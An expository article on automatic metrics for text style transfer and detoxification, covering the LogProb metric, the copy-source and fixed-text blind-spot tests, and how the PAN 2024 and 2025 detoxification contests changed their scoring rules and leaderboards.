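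Language-model judges avoid lists, since the prompt can name the style and ask about everything else. But good judges are large, and small ones are unreliable. Pauli and colleagues therefore propose LogProb, which uses a small language model without asking it for a rating. It measures how probable the model finds the output after each of three instructions:

- s: rewrite the sentence in the target style
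- a: paraphrase the sentence
- r: repeat the sentence

For the i-th token of the output (a word or part of a word), let pᵢ(s), pᵢ(a) and pᵢ(r) be its probabilities given the source, the instruction and the output's earlier tokens. With n tokens, the content score is

C = (1/n) Σᵢ log max( pᵢ(s), pᵢ(a), pᵢ(r) )

The score uses the maximum of the three probabilities because a token needs to be likely under only one instruction. "Would" may be likely in a polite rewrite and very unlikely in a repetition, while a place name may be likely in all three outputs. Averaging the probabilities would penalize "would" for being absent from the source, as BLEU does. If a token is improbable under every instruction, it isn't explained by copying, paraphrasing or the style change, and has probably altered the content. The logarithm makes such tokens lower the sum sharply. A probability of 0.5 contributes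 −0.7, and a probability of 0.001 contributes −6.9.

The style score looks at the difference between instructions:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ [ pᵢ(s) − max( pᵢ(a), pᵢ(r) ) ]

The score is high when the output contains tokens that the model assigns high probability to after a request for the target style, but not after a request to paraphrase or repeat. It requires no classifier or labelled data for the style.

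Pauli and colleagues do not report LogProb scores for the common ways of gaming a metric, but the formulas allow a rough calculation. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each one applies to every token of the output.

| Output | p(s) | p(a) | p(r) | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, faithful rewrite | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.69 | 0.30 |
| Exact copy | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.39 |
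| Unrelated sentence in the target style | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −3.91 | 0.01 |

An exact copy gets nearly the maximum content score, as it should, and a negative style score. The unrelated sentence gets a low content score. More surprisingly, its style score is about zero, although a style classifier would accept the sentence. A classifier receives only the output, while LogProb measures how likely the output is as a rewrite of the input. Some words in the unrelated sentence may be easy to predict from the words before them, but this is true under all three instructions, so the difference stays small.

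This would make the mixture baseline unattractive even with corpus averages. With 40% copies and 60% unrelated sentences, the average style score is about −0.15, and no other proportion brings it much above zero. Adding style words should also score poorly. Suppose an output puts "Furthermore, moreover" in front of a seven-word input, each added word has a probability of about 0.01 under all three instructions, and the model then predicts that the rest will repeat the input. S is then −0.30 and C is −1.03, both worse than the faithful rewrite's scores. These predictions still need to be tested on real outputs.

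By these formulas, LogProb can also score an inaccurate rewrite above a faithful one. Suppose a timid 12-token rewrite copies 11 tokens and replaces the twelfth with a wrong name of probability 0.001. Its content score is (11 × −0.01 − 6.91) / 12, or about −0.59, which is better than the −0.69 of the bold, faithful rewrite. LogProb permits style changes, but it still gives copied tokens higher probabilities than reworded ones. It may also miss dropped information, because a missing phrase leaves no improbable token except perhaps at the gap.

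### LogProb against judges of the same size

The next table gives the content results for smaller Llama 3 models, used either as judges or for LogProb. The 1B judge has no row because more than half of its answers did not follow the requested format.

| Method | System outputs | Human rewrites | New test set | New set, sentiment only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
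| LogProb, 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Judge, 3B | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| LogProb, 3B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| LogProb, 1B | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.37 | −0.18 |

At 3B, LogProb clearly works better than using the model as a judge. At 8B, the judge is slightly ahead on the new set, and Pauli and colleagues recommend it at that size. LogProb is also about five times as fast, at 0.04 seconds per output for the 3B model compared with 0.20 seconds for the judge.

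On the sentiment rewrites, none of the three LogProb correlations differs significantly from zero. BLEU also had its most negative correlation on these rewrites, which suggests that the timid ones stayed especially close to their sources. If so, LogProb probably failed for the reason in the example with the wrong name. Another possible cause is that asking for a more positive headline makes some changes of fact quite likely. Fifty rewrites are too few to separate the two explanations, but LogProb is a poor choice for sentiment under either one.

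Results for style varied by collection. Averaged over five older collections, the 70B judge had a correlation of 0.46 with human style ratings, compared with 0.32 for LogProb at 8B and 0.29 at 3B. But both versions of LogProb beat the 70B judge on three of the five. On simplification, LogProb at 8B had a correlation of 0.50 on a small collection of human rewrites and −0.02 on a collection of system outputs. A metric that matches human ratings on one set of outputs may therefore fail on another, even when the task is the same.

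### Submitting the source as the answer

Pauli and colleagues' set contains no exact copies, since every rewrite was meant to change the style. He, Zhang and colleagues had earlier tested copies in the neighboring fields of translation and summarization. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), they damaged good human text and checked whether each metric's score fell. Their copy-source test replaced the human text with the source, so a German sentence served as its own English translation and a whole news article as its own summary.

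Higher scores are better for every metric in the table. COMET-QE is a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. BARTScore's faithfulness score is the average log probability of the summary's tokens given the article. UniEval is a trained model that answers yes-or-no questions about quality.

| Metric | Task | Human text | Copied source |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE | German to English | 0.114 | 0.126 |
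| COMET-QE | Chinese to English | 0.062 | 0.073 |
| COMET | German to English | 0.531 | −0.079 |
| BERTScore, recall | Summarization | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| BERTScore, F1 | Summarization | 0.223 | 0.065 |
| BARTScore, faithfulness | Summarization | −1.376 | −0.368 |
| UniEval, overall | Summarization | 0.864 | 0.920 |

COMET-QE rated untranslated German slightly above a professional English translation. Its multilingual encoder places sentences with the same meaning close together, and the metric doesn't check which language the output is in. Adding a reference solved the problem for translation but not for summarization, where COMET scored a copy of the source almost the same as the human summary (−0.584 and −0.575).

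The other failures have different causes. Recall measures how much of the reference the output covers, and a full article covers nearly all of it. BARTScore averages over tokens, so a copied article is not penalized for its length. When He and colleagues used the sum, the copy fell to −166.25, well below the human summary's −82.95, though a sum would also favor summaries that are too short. UniEval's failure is the most familiar from style transfer. An article is coherent and consistent with itself, so the individual scores are defensible, but the overall score is misleading because none of its components measures whether the text is shorter.

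LogProb's content score is closely related to BARTScore's faithfulness score, so it too is safe to use only with a style score for the same sentence.

He et al. suggest that competition organizers reject submissions that match the source, check the length of summaries and run a language detector on translations. In style transfer, the style classifier takes the place of the language detector. Rejecting near matches would be too strict for formality transfer, where small edits are often correct, so counting exact copies is safer.

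Some of their other tests bear on the remaining scores. GPT-2 gave human-written encyclopedia paragraphs a perplexity of 25.6, but gave random strings of the ten most common four-token phrases only 4.5. By this measure of fluency, strings that begin like "in the middle of the site of the" are much more fluent than real prose. Appending 30 copies of a paragraph's last four tokens also lowered its perplexity, from 21.8 to 8.1.

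UniEval also gave a high score to a fixed text. He et al. submitted the same few words for every article, stating that the summary was coherent, consistent and relevant. This text received an overall score of 0.905, higher than the human summaries. ROUGE-L reversed the order, with 0.126 for the fixed text and 0.286 for the human summaries. A style-transfer judge could be tested the same way, using an output that only states that it is a faithful and formal rewrite.

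He et al. also found that metrics based on a model's own probabilities tended to favor text from the same model, a bias that could affect LogProb. GPT-2 small, for instance, gave its own outputs a perplexity of 21.1 and those of the larger GPT-2 models about 24.4. A researcher who compares a Llama-based system with others should therefore not compute LogProb with Llama alone.

Later work on grammar correction found the same kind of vulnerability. In *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025) designed systems to exploit four metrics, one of them based on large language models, that agree well with human judgments. These adversarial systems scored higher than the best genuine ones. The study does not repeat the copy-source test, but it is relevant here because grammar correction has much in common with formality transfer.

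### How far constructed errors resemble real ones

GPT-4o-mini wrote 80% of Pauli and colleagues' rewrites, and its errors were made on instruction. A model told to swap some key information may choose something conspicuous, such as the name of a streaming service. Mistakes that models make by accident can be harder to notice, like the reversed claim in the student essay that Claude Haiku revised. The judge's correlation of 0.78 could therefore be lower on real outputs. Similarly, He and colleagues concede that their own synthetic errors do not cover real-world mistakes well.

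Conversely, the set may make similarity metrics look worse than they would in practice. By design, half of its rewrites contain a content error, and these are the rewrites closest to the source. A modern system may make such errors rarely, and they may be no more common in rewrites that stay close to the source than in those that change more. BLEU would then be uninformative about content, as it was on GPT-4o-mini's rewrites, but it would not systematically give the wrong output a higher score.

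The share of outputs that contain errors also affects how often a metric's flags are correct. Suppose a judge flags 90% of rewrites with content errors and 5% of faithful ones. On a test set where half the rewrites contain errors, about 95% of its flags are correct. If only 2% of a system's outputs contain errors, correct flags make up 0.9 × 2% = 1.8% of all outputs and false alarms make up 0.05 × 98% = 4.9%, so only about 27% of the flags are correct.

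Because the data comes in pairs, a more direct measure than correlation would be the share of source sentences for which a metric scores the faithful rewrite above the faulty one, where guessing gets 50%. This would remove the effect of differences between sources, such as some sentences being easier to reword than others. Anyone could calculate it from the released data, and could add an exact copy and an unrelated sentence for each source.

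Someone has to read a random sample of real outputs next to their inputs to learn how common such errors are. Even 200 outputs would help. If four contained a content error, the true rate would probably be between 0.5% and 5%, which is enough to tell whether lost meaning is a system's main problem.

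## Detoxification competitions and their changing scoring rules

Public competitions test a scoring rule in a way a single study can't, because dozens of teams know the rule in advance and want to win. Three competitions have asked teams to rewrite toxic sentences as neutral ones, and the organizers changed the scoring rule between the second and third.

### From one language to fifteen

The 2022 contest was in Russian only. Fifteen systems rewrote the same 875 toxic sentences from social networks, and people rated the results for fluency, content and toxicity, according to *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*.

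PAN, a series of text-analysis contests at the CLEF conference, began running a detoxification task in 2024, with nine languages. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy et al., 2024) reports 31 submissions, 17 of which received human evaluation. Most of the toxicity was swearing in sentences that also had content worth keeping. The 2025 edition added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English), for which teams got no training pairs. It kept the same 600 test sentences for each of the original nine languages, so the two years' scoring formulas can be compared on the same inputs (Dementieva, Protasov et al., 2025, *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*).

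TextDetox's *Multilingual Text Detoxification* page on GitHub lists the 2024 and 2025 contests and a metric study for a 2026 conference, but it is unclear from the page whether there was a 2026 contest.

Both PAN contests included three simple baselines. Duplicate returns the input unchanged. Delete removes every word on a list of toxic terms, which has 133 entries for Hindi and 141,000 for Russian. Back-translation translates the sentence into English, detoxifies the translation and translates it back.

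### The 2024 score

The 2024 formula keeps the per-sentence product of the original J but changes the factors:

J = (1/n) Σᵢ STA(yᵢ) × SIM(xᵢ, yᵢ) × ChrF(yᵢ, rᵢ)

Here x is the toxic input, y is the output, and r is a human rewrite. STA is the probability that the output is neutral, according to a toxicity classifier. SIM is the cosine similarity of LaBSE embeddings. ChrF measures the overlap in character sequences between the output and the human rewrite, and it replaces a fluency classifier.

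A copied input has a SIM of 1, and its ChrF is fairly high because many human rewrites change only a few words, so only STA can keep its score low. The table gives J on the 2024 test set. SmurfCat came first on the automatic leaderboard.

| Language | Duplicate | Delete | Back-translation | SmurfCat | Human rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.061 | 0.447 | 0.506 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| Spanish | 0.090 | 0.319 | 0.275 | 0.562 | 0.709 |
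| German | 0.287 | 0.362 | 0.233 | 0.678 | 0.733 |
| Chinese | 0.069 | 0.175 | 0.027 | 0.178 | 0.201 |
| Arabic | 0.294 | 0.456 | 0.206 | 0.626 | 0.695 |
| Hindi | 0.035 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.355 | 0.298 |
| Ukrainian | 0.032 | 0.328 | 0.201 | 0.692 | 0.790 |
| Russian | 0.048 | 0.255 | 0.223 | 0.634 | 0.732 |
| Amharic | 0.217 | 0.270 | 0.075 | 0.378 | 0.601 |
| Average | 0.126 | 0.302 | 0.205 | 0.523 | 0.608 |

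Copying the input scores badly on average, but much better in German, Arabic and Amharic. In German, it gets a J of 0.287. If the copied inputs overlap with the human rewrites about as much as Delete's outputs do (a ChrF of 0.80), the classifier gave these toxic sentences an average probability of about 0.36 of being neutral.

In Chinese and Hindi, the classifier instead underrated the human rewrites, giving them average neutral probabilities of only 0.27 and 0.37, although human raters scored them at 0.96 and 0.98 for removing toxicity. As a result, deleting listed words nearly tied with SmurfCat in Chinese, and SmurfCat scored higher than the human rewrites in Hindi.

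### What people preferred in 2024

The final 2024 ranking came from crowd workers, who judged 100 test sentences per language. They saw the input and the rewrite in random order and chose the more offensive one. The rewrite scored 1 if they chose the input, 0 if they chose the rewrite and 0.5 if they chose neither. They also judged whether the two texts had the same meaning, and rated each sentence separately for fluency. A rewrite passed on fluency if its rating was at least as high as its input's. The organizers multiplied the three results as in J.

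| System | Automatic J, average | Human J, average | Automatic J, English | Human J, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmurfCat (fine-tuned mT0) | 0.523 | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.832 |
| nikita.sushko (fine-tuned mT0) | 0.465 | 0.712 | 0.553 | 0.702 |
| SomethingAwful (mostly prompted Llama 3) | 0.431 | 0.774 | 0.522 | 0.864 |
| cake (prompted Kimi) | 0.316 | 0.654 | 0.408 | 0.907 |
| Delete | 0.302 | 0.560 | 0.447 | 0.470 |
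| Back-translation | 0.205 | 0.411 | 0.506 | 0.726 |

Across the 18 systems and baselines with human scores in all nine languages, the automatic and human rankings by average score have a Spearman correlation of about 0.89. In English alone, across 20 systems and baselines, the correlation is only about 0.15. Some of that weakness is noise, since many systems were close together and each was judged on only 100 sentences. But it is hard to attribute to chance that the system cake ranked 18th of 20 on automatic J in English and first with human raters. Its rewrites were freer than most, so they had less in common with both the input and the human rewrite, and the formula penalized them for each difference.

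Delete shows the reverse problem. In English, it had the highest embedding similarity of the 20 (0.956) but the lowest human score for content (0.63). Deletion isn't always so harmful, since German raters gave Delete 0.99 for content.

Dementieva and colleagues report that some teams optimized for the metrics, which everyone could track on a public leaderboard, and they warn of overfitting. SmurfCat generated several candidates for each input and used the contest's toxicity and similarity models to pick one. It came first on the automatic leaderboard and second with human raters, but only eighth in English. Its system was evidently good, but not as good as the automatic scores suggested.

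### Testing replacements on the 2024 ratings

The organizers then used the human ratings to look for better measures. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* covers 16,600 rated input-output pairs from 20 systems. The total is below 18,000 because two teams entered only English and Russian. The study calculated Spearman correlations separately for each language.

ChrF had almost no correlation with rated fluency in Arabic, German, Chinese, English and Ukrainian. xCOMET, a machine translation metric that considers the input, output and reference together, correlated positively with it in every language, though only weakly in German and Hindi.

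For content, the study tried replacing similarity to the input with a weighted sum:

SIM = 0.4 × cos(input, output) + 0.6 × cos(output, reference)

The evidence for this change is mixed. Plain similarity to the input agreed better with raters in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi. The study suggests raters may favor outputs that stay close to the source. A toxicity score that also used the input and the reference did better than the classifier's probability alone in every language except English.

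The old J had the lowest correlation with the overall human score in all nine languages. The new combination had the highest in five. In the other four, multiplying only xCOMET and toxicity, without the separate similarity score, correlated better than the new combination.

The study also tested language-model judges on the outputs of six systems held out from training. Llama 3.3 70B agreed most closely with people on fluency in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Ukrainian. GPT-4.1 mini did well on toxicity in every language, and the new classifier-based toxicity score beat all the judges only in Chinese. On content, the weighted similarity beat the general-purpose judges in six languages. A much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on ratings of the other 14 systems, was the best judge of toxicity in five languages and strong on content in most.

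These 20 systems did not include Duplicate, so the study could not show how the new measures would score a copy. It could show only that they agreed better with human judgments on ordinary attempts.

### The 2025 score

The 2025 contest adopted the new measures:

J = (1/n) Σᵢ TOX(xᵢ, yᵢ, rᵢ) × SIM(xᵢ, yᵢ, rᵢ) × xCOMET(xᵢ, yᵢ, rᵢ)

Dementieva and colleagues describe the toxicity term in words, as the classifier's probability adjusted by two rules. The score is 0 if the classifier rates the output as more toxic than the input, and 1 if it rates the output as less toxic than the human rewrite. The nine-language study also gives a score of 1 for a tie with the human rewrite.

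The zero rule gives no credit to outputs that are more toxic than the input. Without it, a fluent rewrite that kept the meaning and added an insult would still get a small score. The cap gives no extra toxicity credit to outputs that are more neutral than the human rewrite. Without it, a system could gain by deleting a harmless but emotional phrase, or adding polite words, to raise the classifier score from 0.90 to 0.99. Such changes may also lower the similarity score.

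The cap also helps when the classifier is wrong about a whole language, so good Hindi rewrites no longer lose most of their points to the classifier's tendency to rate Hindi text as toxic. But when the classifier wrongly rates a particular human rewrite as toxic, scores can be too high, because almost any output will then reach the cap.

*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, the paper by the team that won the automatic leaderboard, prints a different formula:

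STA = ( p + share of human rewrites with p ≤ p_ref ) / 2

Here p is the probability that the output is neutral, and p_ref is the same probability for a human rewrite. The inequality appears to be reversed, because it gives the bonus to outputs no cleaner than the human version, but according to the paper, the term penalizes outputs more toxic than the human rewrites. The next table uses invented probabilities, with 0.05 for the input and 0.90 for a single human rewrite.

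| Output | p | Organizers' rules | Printed formula | Inequality reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner than the human rewrite | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.475 | 0.975 |
| Slightly less clean | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.900 | 0.400 |
| Copy of the input | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| More toxic than the input | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.510 | 0.010 |

Under the printed formula, the least toxic output gets the lowest score. Reversing the inequality corrects the ranking, but the new formula still differs from the organizers' rule. It averages two numbers and doesn't give a score of zero to outputs that add toxicity.

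The published scores don't fully fit either account. Human rewrites have a toxicity score of exactly 1.0 in every language checked, which fits the organizers' cap if ties count. Both versions of the averaged formula would give less than 1 unless the classifier was certain about every rewrite. But copied inputs score between 0.53 and 0.73 in Amharic, Arabic, German, English, Spanish and Hindi. Under the organizers' rules, this would mean that the classifier rated toxic inputs as more likely to be neutral than toxic. A badly calibrated new classifier could explain that. So could a rule that gave about half credit for matching the input, as the human evaluation does, but neither paper describes one. For reproducing the scores, the organizers' released evaluation script is a safer source for the formula than either paper.

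### What a copied input earns

The similarity and xCOMET terms are easier to check. In 2024 the average embedding similarity between the English inputs and their human rewrites was 0.820. A copy of the input should therefore have a 2025 SIM of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.820 = 0.892, and a human rewrite should have 0.4 × 0.820 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.928. Both match the published values. The copy's SIM is only 0.036 below the human rewrite's and is higher than that of every other system on the English leaderboard.

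xCOMET is also kind to copies. In Amharic, Arabic, German, Spanish and Hindi, they have a higher xCOMET score than the winning system's rewrites. The table shows what an English copy earns under each version.

| Version | Toxicity | Content | Third factor | J of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 automatic | Low | 1 | ChrF with the human rewrite | 0.061 |
| 2024 human | 0.5 (neither is more offensive) | 1 | 1 (equally fluent) | 0.5 in principle |
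| 2025 automatic | 0.533 | 0.892 | 0.739 | 0.353 |
| 2025 judge | 0.5 | 1 | 0.739 | 0.370 |

The toxicity term accounts for most of the rise in English. If a copy's toxicity score in 2025 were 0.1 instead of 0.533, its J would be about 0.07, close to its 2024 level.

Duplicate wasn't part of the human evaluation, but the team gangopsa's Chinese entry was nearly a copy of the input, with an embedding similarity of 0.999 and the same automatic J as Duplicate. Raters gave it 0.51 for toxicity, 1.00 for content and 0.73 for fluency, for a J of 0.373. The fluency score should have been almost 1, so raters probably weren't consistent when they saw nearly the same sentence twice. A copy that received the full J of 0.5 in every language would have beaten back-translation's human average of 0.411.

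The next table gives selected 2025 results.

| Language | Duplicate | Delete | Back-translation | GemDetox | Human rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.265 | 0.446 | 0.742 |
| English | 0.353 | 0.473 | 0.684 | 0.734 | 0.822 |
| Spanish | 0.566 | 0.603 | 0.528 | 0.686 | 0.863 |
| Russian | 0.424 | 0.514 | 0.696 | 0.749 | 0.867 |
| Chinese | 0.477 | 0.516 | 0.290 | 0.618 | 0.850 |
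| Average, nine original languages | 0.475 | 0.536 | 0.481 | 0.685 | 0.854 |
| Italian | 0.653 | 0.668 | 0.462 | 0.784 | 0.918 |
| Tatar | 0.510 | 0.573 | 0.254 | 0.556 | 0.825 |
| Average, six new languages | 0.482 | 0.510 | 0.342 | 0.643 | 0.847 |

On the nine original languages, the Duplicate baseline, which copies its input unchanged, went from 24% of the top team's automatic score in 2024 to 69% in 2025. It still ranked near the bottom overall, so the new formula didn't make copying a winning strategy. But readers can mistake its J of 0.475 for the score of a mediocre system that tried to detoxify the text.

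In Amharic, the Duplicate baseline, which copies the input, beat the overall winner, GemDetox. This was partly because GemDetox's outputs were poor. When the team read 150 of its own Amharic outputs, it found that about 30% were ungrammatical or meaningless. Another team, SVATS, also finished above GemDetox in Amharic. Its scores there are identical to Duplicate's on every automatic and judge measure, so it probably submitted the inputs unchanged.

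The zero rule should be changed to give a score of 0 to any output that isn't less toxic than the input by some minimum amount. Every exact copy would then score 0. Without the minimum, teams could get around the rule by changing a comma.

### The judge's leaderboard

In the call for participation for TextDetox 2025, the organizers promised a "more advanced evaluation" for the final leaderboard and said the details would follow. Withholding those details was a sensible precaution, because teams can't tune a system to a measure they haven't seen.

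For the second leaderboard, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B judged toxicity and content on 100 sentences per language. xCOMET still measured fluency. Dementieva and colleagues had also tried to train a fluency judge, but 11,295 of their 12,279 training examples were positive, and the models learned to label every example fluent. However, the nine-language study reports that a fine-tuned fluency judge had the best correlation in English, and neither paper explains the difference.

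The judge separates copies from real rewrites better than the automatic formula does. Duplicate averages 0.432 on the original nine languages, against 0.812 for the best team, MetaDetox. But the judge also ranks nine systems above the human rewrites in English, while no team beat them on the automatic leaderboard. The automatic formula almost guarantees that the human rewrites come first, since they get full marks for toxicity and 60% of the marks for similarity before the comparison with the input is counted.

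The effect on individual systems can be large. In English, OpenAI's o3-mini with a simple prompt was well behind the leaders on automatic J (0.688) but tied for first when scored by the judge (0.893). There was no new human evaluation in 2025 to confirm which ranking was better.

### Choosing outputs with the reference

GemDetox used a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters. Its paper describes the last step as follows:

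1. Sample three rewrites of the toxic input.
2. Calculate J for each one, using "the available reference neutral sentence".
3. Submit the rewrite with the highest J.

Many systems generate several candidates and choose one. SmurfCat's method needs only the input and the outputs, so anyone could use it on a new sentence. Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, run an output through their system again if their own classifier still finds it toxic, which doesn't require a reference either. (It didn't help much on the six new languages, where their average of 0.471 was below Duplicate's 0.482.)

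Calculating the 2025 J requires a human rewrite of the same sentence, which a moderator wouldn't have for a new toxic comment. If GemDetox used the human rewrites in the test set to choose the best of three attempts, its scores would overstate what the system can do by itself and wouldn't be comparable with other teams' scores.

It is unclear whether the GemDetox team used human rewrites of the test sentences to choose among its three outputs. Lai-Lopez and colleagues say that the test data came without human rewrites, and the organizers describe releasing only the toxic sentences. The team may have used references only on the development set, in which case the paper doesn't explain how it chose among the test outputs. Or it may have used the human rewrite of a similar training sentence as the reference. The paper doesn't say which references were "available", or report a score without the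 selection step.

Even a small advantage would matter, because GemDetox led MetaDetox by only 0.6852 to 0.6850 on the original nine languages and beat the organizers' mT0 baseline by only 0.010. If the J values of the three candidates are independent and roughly normally distributed, the highest is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. A standard deviation of 0.012 would then be enough to produce the whole lead over the baseline, and the J values of different rewrites of one sentence probably vary by more than that.

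On the judge's leaderboard, GemDetox came second among the teams in both groups of languages. Its average over all 15 languages was 0.767, slightly ahead of MetaDetox at 0.764. Its rewrites were therefore competitive under a measure that the team hadn't used to select them. This check is only partly independent, because the judge's J still includes xCOMET, which depends on the reference. Scoring the first of the three rewrites for every input would show how much of the result came from the model rather than the selection.
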